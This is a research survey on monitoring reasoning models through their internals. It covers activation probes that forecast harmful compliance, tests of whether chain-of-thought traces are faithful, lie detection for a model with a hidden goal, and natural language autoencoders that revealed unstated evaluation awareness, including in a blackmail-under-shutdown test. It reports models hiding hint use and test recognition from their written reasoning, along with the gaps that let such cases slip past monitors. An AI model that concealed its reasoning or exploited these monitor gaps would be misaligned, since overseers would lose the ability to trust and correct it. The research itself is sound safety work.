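*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a model's activations can predict if it will comply with a harmful request. It studied open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had become less safe after further training on mathematics and science. Their reasoning traces often mixed objections to a request with plans for fulfilling it. In one case, the model identified a task as illegal and wrote in its trace that it should not respond, but then gave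 harmful instructions in its reply.

The probe was linear and used the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. In a small comparison with 100 training and 60 test examples, it had a higher F1 score than GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews afterwards showed that they had picked up on superficial cues such as the length of the trace.

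On the full test sets for one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 scores for detecting safe replies were 69, 71 and 74 on three benchmarks of harmful requests, while the best text-based monitor scored 52, 52 and 65. The probe's lead was less consistent on a measure of how well a monitor ranks cases across all thresholds. On that measure, a text classifier clearly beat the probe for one of the two models distilled from R1 (61 to 54) and roughly matched it for the other.

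The comparison also mixes differences in input and training. The probe used activations while the other methods used text, but it was also trained on labelled examples of how this particular model behaves. Several of the text classifiers were instead trained to judge whether a passage is harmful, which is a different task from predicting whether a model will refuse. Chan and colleagues did fine-tune ModernBERT, a much smaller language model, on the traces to predict refusals. It came within 9 points of the probe on one benchmark and fell far behind on the other two.

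More usefully, the probe could predict from the activations after 20 sentences of reasoning whether a reply up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. A score of 50 before any reasoning means that the request itself accounts for a good part of the forecast. Probes trained only on complete traces forecast distant replies better than probes trained to look that far ahead, which suggests that the outcome is often largely settled early. A developer could use such a forecast to stop a harmful reply before the model begins it.

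A probe can forecast a behaviour without having found anything that causes it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence for a different decision, whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a linear probe could predict that decision before the model produced any reasoning tokens. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

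### What the shape of a trajectory adds

Reading a probe at successive tokens shows how its prediction changes over a trace, which a single reading can't show. For example, two traces might both end with a 60% predicted chance of a harmful reply, even though one fell from 90% and the other rose from 20%. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this series of readings a probe trajectory and tests whether its shape improves predictions in seven reasoning models.

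The readings first have to be stable enough to have a shape. A probe that saw only the latest token changed its output by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chrabąszcz and colleagues solve this with a running maximum. A small network transforms each activation into a new vector z, and at every step the probe keeps the largest value seen so far in each dimension:

z̄ₜ = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ).

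A final layer turns z̄ₜ into a probability, which can still fall as well as rise because some dimensions count against the prediction.

AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. In predicting harmful replies on one benchmark, probes with the running maximum had an average AUROC of 92.5%, against 72.0% for probes that used a single token. Three language models also read the traces to predict the replies, and the best of them scored between 75% and 88%, depending on which model had written the trace.

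A second small classifier then predicts the outcome from features of each trajectory, such as its average, its trend, the jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins, and how often it crosses its average. The most informative features for predicting harmful replies were where the trajectory settled and how that compared with its peak. For wrong answers in mathematics, the most informative were measures of how erratically the trajectory moved. Predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after 5% of the trace as after all of it, so the classifier may partly be recognising questions that are hard for the model.

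Trajectory features helped most when the ordinary probe was weak. For harmful replies, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested 112 combinations of training data, test data and model. In the 34 where the ordinary probe scored below 70%, trajectory features added 21.7 points on average. Some of these probes could be improved simply by reversing their verdicts. For one Gemma 4 model, a probe trained on one dataset scored 30.7% on another, so reversing its verdicts would give 69.3%. A trajectory classifier reached 80.2% without any labels from the new dataset that could have taught it to reverse the verdicts, and 93.3% with labels from that dataset.

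In mathematics, the gains were smaller and transferred less well. Within one set of problems, trajectory features added 6.3 points on types of problem the classifier had not seen. When the researchers trained the classifier on one set of problems and tested it on another, the features gave no gain in either direction for five of the seven models.

Trace monitors most need help when the reasoning looks safe and the reply is harmful. In the datasets Chrabąszcz and colleagues examined, this happened in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model. When the trace and reply disagreed about harm, both the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier caught about 40% of harmful replies while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If a monitor that catches 80% of harmful replies missed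 only cases like these, a probe that caught 40% of the misses would raise the total to 88%. That benefit would come from reading activations, since the experiment doesn't show that the shape of the trajectory adds to it.

### How much the words already contain

Activations at a reasoning token also encode the text up to that point, so a probe may detect something that is already clear from the text. Controls for this possibility give different results at different stages of a trace.

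*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) measures how much a trace's words reveal about the answer. Wang and Wei gave a language model fixed traces and asked it for the final answer, without using an activation probe. In one set of 1,500 examples, the model was right 49.9% of the time without the trace and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.5%. Putting every word in random order lowered it to 69.6%, which still preserves 57% of the trace's benefit. When blocks of three words were kept together, accuracy was 78.3%. Deleting explicit statements of the answer made little difference, and substituting Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The trace's words are thus strong evidence about the answer even in random order, and a probe can use that evidence without access to hidden reasoning.

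When a problem needs many steps, the finished trace must contain some of the information needed to obtain the model's answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a shallow circuit, which could not do serial reasoning itself, can obtain the answer from the question and the finished trace, because only one more forward pass is needed. A probe's success in predicting the answer at that point therefore doesn't show that the activations contain more than the text. The theorem guarantees only that such a circuit exists, not that a practical monitor would find the answer.

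Earlier in the trace, a probe may be detecting the next few words rather than the model's final answer. A model that is about to write "B" must have activations that lead to "B", whether or not B will be its final choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two by probing just before a model mentioned an option it would later reject. On a synthetic reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, one probe predicted the upcoming mention with 96.6% accuracy. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In the same task, accuracy on the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it and 85.7% one token before.

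A similar effect may help Chan and colleagues' probe when it reads the end of a complete trace, since a model about to refuse is already preparing the first words of its refusal. Predictions made dozens of sentences ahead are much harder to explain this way.

Han and colleagues found the reverse pattern on ordinary multiple-choice questions, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer did much better than the probe for the next option mentioned. Even before the trace had referred to any option, the final-answer probe beat a fixed guess by 40 percentage points. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time. It was therefore predicting what this particular model would say, which another model that solved the question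 would often fail to do.

Probes don't always find this early signal. With a smaller model distilled from R1, a probe a quarter of the way through the trace scored 29%, against 27% for always guessing the most common letter. But that probe pooled only 64 tokens and was weaker by design. Han and colleagues changed the task, model and type of probe between experiments, so we can't tell which of these determines whether the final answer is readable early.

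Another control tests whether a monitor needs activations from the original run. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Each monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that switches on after the conversation ends and uses the model's stored activations. They then ran the same model on altered versions of each conversation: a paraphrase, the exact words packed into a single message, or the original exchange with a notice that it was a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each version, always to predict what had happened in the original run.

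For Qwen3-14B, the monitor with the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 in the hint task. Both versions that kept the exact words scored 0.95, and the paraphrase scored 0.88. The exact words therefore preserved about 98% of the monitor's advantage over chance (0.5), and the paraphrase preserved about 83%. The original activations scored highest in both tasks and in every model tested, but never by more than 0.014 over the best alternative. Their lead was often larger on questions where paraphrasing changed how the model behaved.

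Most of what these monitors used was therefore information that the model could regenerate from a saved transcript. This finding applies less directly to reasoning traces, because the study switched reasoning off and used adapters that are much more flexible than a linear probe. The controls used the same model throughout, so they don't show that a different model reading the text would do as well. On that point, Oldfield and colleagues cite several recent studies in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over text-only predictors.

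There is good evidence that a probe on reasoning tokens has an advantage over the text early in some traces, before the text has named an answer, but the evidence is weak near the end. The exact size of the advantage is unknown because none of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare the probe with a large language model fine-tuned on the same partial traces and labels. The probe would still use less compute under every control.

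In some cases, no reader could detect a lie from the text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been given that goal in training and was lying, and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe had been trained on other conversations, in which the context usually showed whether a statement was false. It read activations from the question and the denial, not from reasoning tokens. The result shows that activations can hold safety-relevant information that is missing from the text, but not how often they do so while a model is reasoning.

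## Using internals to test whether a trace is faithful

A CoT monitor's verdict is less useful if the trace omits or misstates what produced the answer. Researchers can check for this by changing the prompt or the trace and seeing how the answer changes, or by examining the model's internal computation.

### What text-only tests can show

In the most common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as an expert's opinion that the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer and check whether the trace acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hint-driven answers whose trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

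What a monitor can catch depends heavily on which text it reads. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of hint-influenced cases, neither the trace nor the answer contained an acknowledgement. A monitor that looks for a mention of the hint can't catch those cases.

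Other tests edit the trace. Early answering, also called forced answering, cuts the trace short to check whether the answer depended on the missing text. Researchers can also insert an error and see whether it carries through, or paraphrase the trace to see whether the exact wording matters. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried such edits on Claude models in 2023 and found that the trace's influence on the answer varied widely between tasks.

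These edits measure how much an answer depends on the text, which is different from whether the text gives the real reasons. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared one such measure with human judgements from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which experts label individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. For a trace of T steps and a final answer a, the measure is

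(1/T) Σ |P(a | full trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|.

Faithful traces scored lower than unfaithful ones, although they should score higher because a high score means that the answer depends on many of the written steps. The measure's AUROC was 0.349, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an argument built around a fixed answer is more fragile.

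A single trace is also hard to judge because models generate text partly at random. Angdembay and colleagues collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong without a hint and right with one, but never mentioned the hint in its trace. When they gave the model the same problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them. In many of these cases, chance may explain the changed answer just as well as the hint does.

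### Probes for motivated reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to identify hint-driven answers from the model's activations. They call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer, aligned if it gives the hinted answer but would have chosen it anyway, and resistant if it keeps a different answer. Resistant responses are easy to recognise from the output, but motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted answer, so the final choice doesn't distinguish them.

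The researchers tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on questions about general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag marking one option as correct, or an earlier reply that the researchers had written and attributed to the model. For the expert and metadata hints, they discarded traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained nonlinear probes on the activations just before the trace and at its end. For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small language model, read the prompt, trace, answer and a description of the hint, then scored how likely the answer was to depend on the hint.

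Before the model had written anything, the probe separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole trace. At the end of the trace the probe did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The early probe's AUROC for distinguishing motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones, was between 65% and 82%. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that a final answer can be readable before the reasoning starts.

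A different set of probes recovered the option the hint had pointed to. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 was 99% accurate at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate at the end. The model therefore still had access to the hint even when the trace never mentioned it.

The two detectors disagreed on one science question. Qwen answered A when asked without any hint. When a metadata tag marked B as correct, it answered B and wrote an argument for B that didn't mention the tag. GPT-5-nano judged that the tag had not influenced the answer, but the probe scored the response 0.954, correctly marking it as motivated.

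As in the study of harmful replies, the comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples of the model's behaviour. The probe could also do well without detecting the hint's influence, by tracking whether the model's answer is correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, so for a model that is usually right, hints that match its original choice are usually correct and hints that change its choice are usually wrong.

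Probes on finished traces partly detect which questions a model finds hard, a related problem that Angdembay and colleagues checked for in their hint experiments. Their trace probes had AUROCs of 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen, but probes that used only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664.

### Whether the answer comes through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that information takes. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the trace: P → C → A. But a transformer's attention steps also let the answer tokens draw on the prompt directly, which opens a shortcut, P → A. Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful trace:

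- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency with a separate language model that reads the trace. For completeness, they block attention from the answer tokens to the prompt and calculate how far the answer probabilities move:

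D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ).

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Blocking attention to the trace instead measures how necessary the trace is to the answer. Another method leaves attention intact and measures how sensitive the model's loss on the answer is to a small change in each token. If prompt tokens account for a large share of this sensitivity, that suggests a shortcut, while a large share from trace tokens suggests that the model is using its trace.

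The science question shows what this approach can miss. Jia and colleagues didn't test it, but we can estimate what their completeness measure would give. Suppose the model assigns B a probability of 97% with the full prompt. Because the trace argues for B, blocking the prompt might lower this only to 95%. If we treat the other options as one, the divergence is about 0.005, so the test detects no shortcut. If the trace had argued for A while the model answered B, blocking the prompt might lower B's probability to 5%, for a divergence of about 2.8.

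The completeness test would therefore catch an answer that contradicts its trace, but probably not a trace that the hint had steered towards B. The probe does flag such a trace, because its labels record whether the hint changed the answer, whether or not it did so through the trace. Both results can be right, since the answer came through the trace but the trace concealed why it favoured B.

A test that blocks attention can also count information as having come through the trace when it reached the answer only through the trace's activations and doesn't appear in its words. By the time the model answers, the activations at the trace tokens already contain information from the prompt, and Mirtaheri and Belkin could read the hint from them.

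Jia and colleagues tested their measures on graduate-level science questions where a hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the attention-blocking measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. In another model, the attention-blocking measure of completeness depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer.

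This comparison is weak validation because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. It also gives no score for detecting unfaithfulness in individual traces. The gradient measures might also reflect length, since a longer trace has more tokens contributing to its share.

### Features shared by direct and trace-based answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder to test whether a model relies on the same features with and without a trace. They run the model both ways, take the activation at the answer position in each run, and pass both activations through the same autoencoder. Some features are active in both runs. The researchers subtract these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

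Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

They read a large fall as evidence that the concepts behind the trace really drive the answer.

The study tested five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic and school science. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random other features had almost none. Overlap between the two runs predicted this effect poorly. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp only 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. In Llama, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so whether a trace is judged faithful depends on which layer researchers examine. Some features with a strong effect did not correspond to anything written in the trace.

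The test includes only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it leaves out those where the written reasoning changes the answer. A monitor might learn the most from reading the traces on those questions. Shared features are also doubtful evidence of faithfulness, because a model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification might well use the same features in both runs. Wang and colleagues do not report a detection score on labelled traces, which would settle the question.

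### Circuits and layer-by-layer readouts

Other researchers compare the written reasoning with the model's internal computation, sentence by sentence. Circuit tracing replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable approximation and follows how each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Tracing every token in a long chain of thought takes too much memory. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces only a few tokens per sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed.

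CIE-Scorer turns each sentence's circuit into a vector and links the vectors into a graph of the whole trace. To represent the displayed reasoning, it builds a second graph from the model's ordinary activations on the same sentences. The distance between the graphs is the unfaithfulness score. Training on labelled traces pulls the two graphs together for faithful traces and pushes them apart for unfaithful ones. Both graphs come from activations, so the method does not compare the circuits with the words directly.

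The table gives the percentage of FaithCoT-Bench traces that each method classified correctly. Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. The datasets cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology.

| Method | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 35.2 | 40.0 | 72.4 | 46.4 |
| Inserted errors | 57.5 | 51.1 | 71.6 | 46.4 |
| Paraphrase | 42.5 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 45.7 |
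| Language-model judge | 52.9 | 61.1 | 73.7 | 70.2 |
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Calling every trace faithful (all models' traces) | 68 | 72 | 77 | 60 |

CIE-Scorer had the highest accuracy of any detector on all four datasets. But most traces in the benchmark are faithful, and the last row shows the accuracy a detector would get by labeling every trace faithful. That row covers traces from all four models, so the figures for Llama alone may differ. Even so, it suggests that much of the apparent success on LogiQA and AQuA could come from the proportion of faithful traces. CIE-Scorer also transferred poorly to and from the algebra problems, usually keeping less than half of its F1 score.

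*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that uses a Jacobian lens to detect unfaithful traces. For each layer, the lens estimates how an activation affects the words the model will later produce. It gives a list of likely words, whereas activation verbalisers write whole descriptions. VERITAS divides each trace into five parts and, for every layer and part, finds words that separate faithful from unfaithful traces of the same question. A simple classifier then predicts whether a trace is faithful from the strength of those words' signals and how they change across the layers and along the trace.

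Words such as "provided", "statement" and "assess" had stronger signals in faithful traces. The researchers also mapped the visible text into the same space as the internal readouts. The visible and internal paths were more similar in faithful traces, especially near the end.

VERITAS's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful traces, averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B over five datasets. The best alternatives reached 65.5% and 64.4%. Language-model judges did much worse, but they had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Angdembay and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge on FaithCoT-Bench and got an AUROC of 0.782 from the text alone. VERITAS's AUROC averaged 0.765 with Qwen and 0.706 with Llama across the benchmark's four datasets. The two studies pooled their data differently, but the comparison casts doubt on VERITAS having a large advantage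 over a capable model that judges from the text alone.

A more basic problem is that VERITAS replays finished traces through Llama or Qwen, regardless of which model wrote them. Four models wrote the FaithCoT-Bench traces, and ten wrote those in the fifth dataset, BonaFide, so for most traces, the activations come from a different model reading the text. These activations may help classify the text, but they can't show what caused the original model's answer. In BonaFide, the label depends on whether the trace admits to using a hint, which a reader can check without activations.

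### The missing ground truth

Every detection score in these studies depends on first deciding which traces are unfaithful. When researchers plant hints, they usually count a trace as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace didn't mention it. Even this criterion is hard to apply consistently. Young reports that three automatic classifiers, given the same 10,276 cases, produced faithfulness rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

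Planted hints also test for only one kind of omission, where the trace leaves out a fact that researchers put in the prompt and knew to look for. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found traces that disagreed with the reply about harm without any planted hint. A detector trained to recognise the effects of hints may miss such cases.

Human labels avoid this restriction, but a detector might score well on them by recognising wrong answers. In FaithCoT-Bench, 69% of the traces that annotators called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Predicting the labels from answer correctness alone gives an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the text metrics Angdembay and colleagues tried. They think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct.

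The GPT-4o-mini judge had an AUROC of 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. No text metric clearly beat chance on the wrong answers. A linear probe on Llama reached 0.67 on the wrong answers, and its scores had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.05). Combining the probe with the judge gave a modest improvement over the judge alone. This is some of the better evidence that internals add something to a reader's judgement, although it comes from 144 traces and one model.

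Angdembay and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on artificial cases work on human-labelled ones. They created some unfaithful traces by giving a model the correct answer and telling it to write a justification. Probes detected these justifications in all seven models tested, but failed on the human-labelled traces. Probes trained on hint-driven answers did somewhat better. For Llama, those trained on mathematics had an average AUROC of 0.616 across layers on human-labelled traces with wrong answers, but no significant success on those with right answers. For Qwen, the mathematics probes failed on both, although probes trained on hinted logic questions had some success on traces with wrong answers. A high score on planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

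Interventions on activations don't need human labels of faithfulness, but they haven't solved the problem either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as it looked for security flaws in code. Probes detected whether its analysis included steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but text classifiers did about as well. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning corresponds to something the model uses.

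In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same model questions with a false expert opinion. They tried seven forms of activation patching, using activations from runs without the opinion. None reliably restored the original answer more in cases where the opinion had changed it than in matched controls. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too crude to find it. Either way, researchers can know that a hint changed an answer but be unable to check the trace against the mechanism behind the change.

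*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that existing metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness. Improving a model on one metric may therefore not improve it on another.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

Another way to check a trace is to find out which of its steps changed the likely answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do this by letting the model continue many times from each point in its own trace. Let V(s) be the chance that it reaches its original final answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) the chance once it has added the step a. The importance of the step is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

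A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check its work. The first check, of the problem's setup, had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second found a sign error in a point's coordinates and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. The wording of the two steps gave little indication of this difference.

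Du and colleagues then tested how well language models could find the important steps by reading the traces. They used mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B, in which only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Noise in the measurements limited the score a judge could achieve, and the best judge without fine-tuning reached about a ninth of that limit. Models fine-tuned for the task reached roughly half of the limit on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it on traces that ended in a right one. Larger models did little better after fine-tuning, so the text may contain too little information about which steps mattered.

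A planted cue made the written steps matter less. On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses without a cue contained at least one important step. When a cue favoured one verdict, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The answer was usually close to certain before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentioned the cue might have had little effect on the answer.

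An advantage of zero doesn't prove that a step is idle. A model evaluating a logical expression may need to work out one part of it before it can answer. If the model would get that part right on every attempt, writing the step doesn't change the expected result. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 300 steps requires 15,000 continuations at 50 per step. But it doesn't need human labels or activations, so interpretability researchers could use it as an independent standard for testing internal methods that take less compute.

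### What a validated check would be worth to a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads the traces for 100,000 actions, 1,000 of them harmful. The trace reveals the problem in 800 of the harmful cases, and the monitor catches 95% of these, or 760. The trace conceals the problem in the other 200, and the monitor catches none of them, so it misses 240 in all. A faithfulness check with an AUROC of 0.72 might flag roughly half of the misleading traces and a fifth of the others. If all the harmless actions have faithful traces, this check would flag 108 of the 240 missed cases, but also 19,800 harmless actions. Reviewers would have to examine about 184 flagged cases to find each harmful one the monitor missed.

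A check that flagged 90% of misleading traces and 1% of the others would find 180 of the missed cases and raise 990 false alarms. Reviewers would examine six or seven flagged cases for each harmful one. No current internal test has been shown to be this accurate on natural traces.

A weak check can still help developers judge a whole class of traces. Let t be the share of unfaithful traces it flags, f the share of faithful ones, and u the unknown share of traces that are unfaithful. The share it flags overall is F = ut + (1 − u)f, so

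u = (F − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the check flags 50% of unfaithful traces (t = 0.5) and 20% of faithful ones (f = 0.2). If it flags 26% of the traces on one type of task, then about 20% of all traces on that type of task are unfaithful. Developers could use such estimates to decide on which tasks it is reassuring when the monitor flags nothing, and on which they need other evidence.

The estimate depends on t and f being right for the task, but researchers mostly measure them with planted hints. If the check caught 40% of unfaithful traces on the new task instead of 50%, the same 26% would mean that 30% of the traces were unfaithful.

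Even a perfect faithfulness check would not make a monitor competent to judge the reasoning in a trace. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge analyses of security problems, giving them the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer for each problem. The jury's verdicts on the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses matched the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted a claim that null characters in a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. If a check had found that trace faithful, developers would have had more reason to trust the jury's wrong verdict.

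## Translating activations into words and comparing them with the trace

A faithfulness score can show a developer that a trace is incomplete, but not what is missing. An activation verbaliser can suggest what is missing, because it translates activations into text that a person or a CoT monitor can compare with the trace. How useful that comparison is depends on how the verbaliser is trained to describe activations.

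### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from copies of the model they want to study, called the target. Each training step has four parts:

1. The target processes some text. The researchers save one activation h from a middle-to-late layer and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's vector. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
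3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

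If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable or true. In some early runs, the FVE rose while the descriptions became garbled. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 lists the features a language model would probably use to continue a passage. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

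A description can also help the reconstructor find the right vector while getting details wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score how well descriptions fitted an activation. The verbaliser's description fitted better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it fitted better than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. All the altered claims were about the conversation, which a reader can check. The experiment did not cover claims about what the model intends, which are harder to check.

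Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when activations are described in words, claims about the general theme of a text are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means. For instance, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

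### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles answer a researcher's question about a model's activations instead of writing an open-ended description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target model's system prompt, yes-or-no classification of texts, and prediction of the words just before or after the text the activations came from. They ask a question by inserting one or more activations into the oracle's prompt, along with text such as "Is this statement true?"

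Training an oracle requires known answers, whereas an NLA learns from unlabelled activations. Oracle training also takes much less computing power. The oracle for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 90 GPU-hours to train, while reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

With an oracle, a researcher can ask directly whether the model recognises a test, but the question itself suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the target took a user for a Russian speaker could answer "yes" based on the question alone. The researcher would also have to think of asking first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's description is therefore stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes".

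### Evaluation awareness in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A safety test reveals little about ordinary use if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. A trace monitor can detect that recognition only if the model writes it down. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to look for cases where the model recognised a test but didn't mention it in the trace.

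One test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. In a simulated company, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations from the same run included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

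To see how common such cases were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared internal and stated awareness on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the target model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model graded every description for signs that the target recognised a test, and a transcript counted as showing internal awareness if at least one description did. A separate grader searched the transcript for stated awareness. The first grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

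Internal awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic reports internal awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. In conversations with real users of claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

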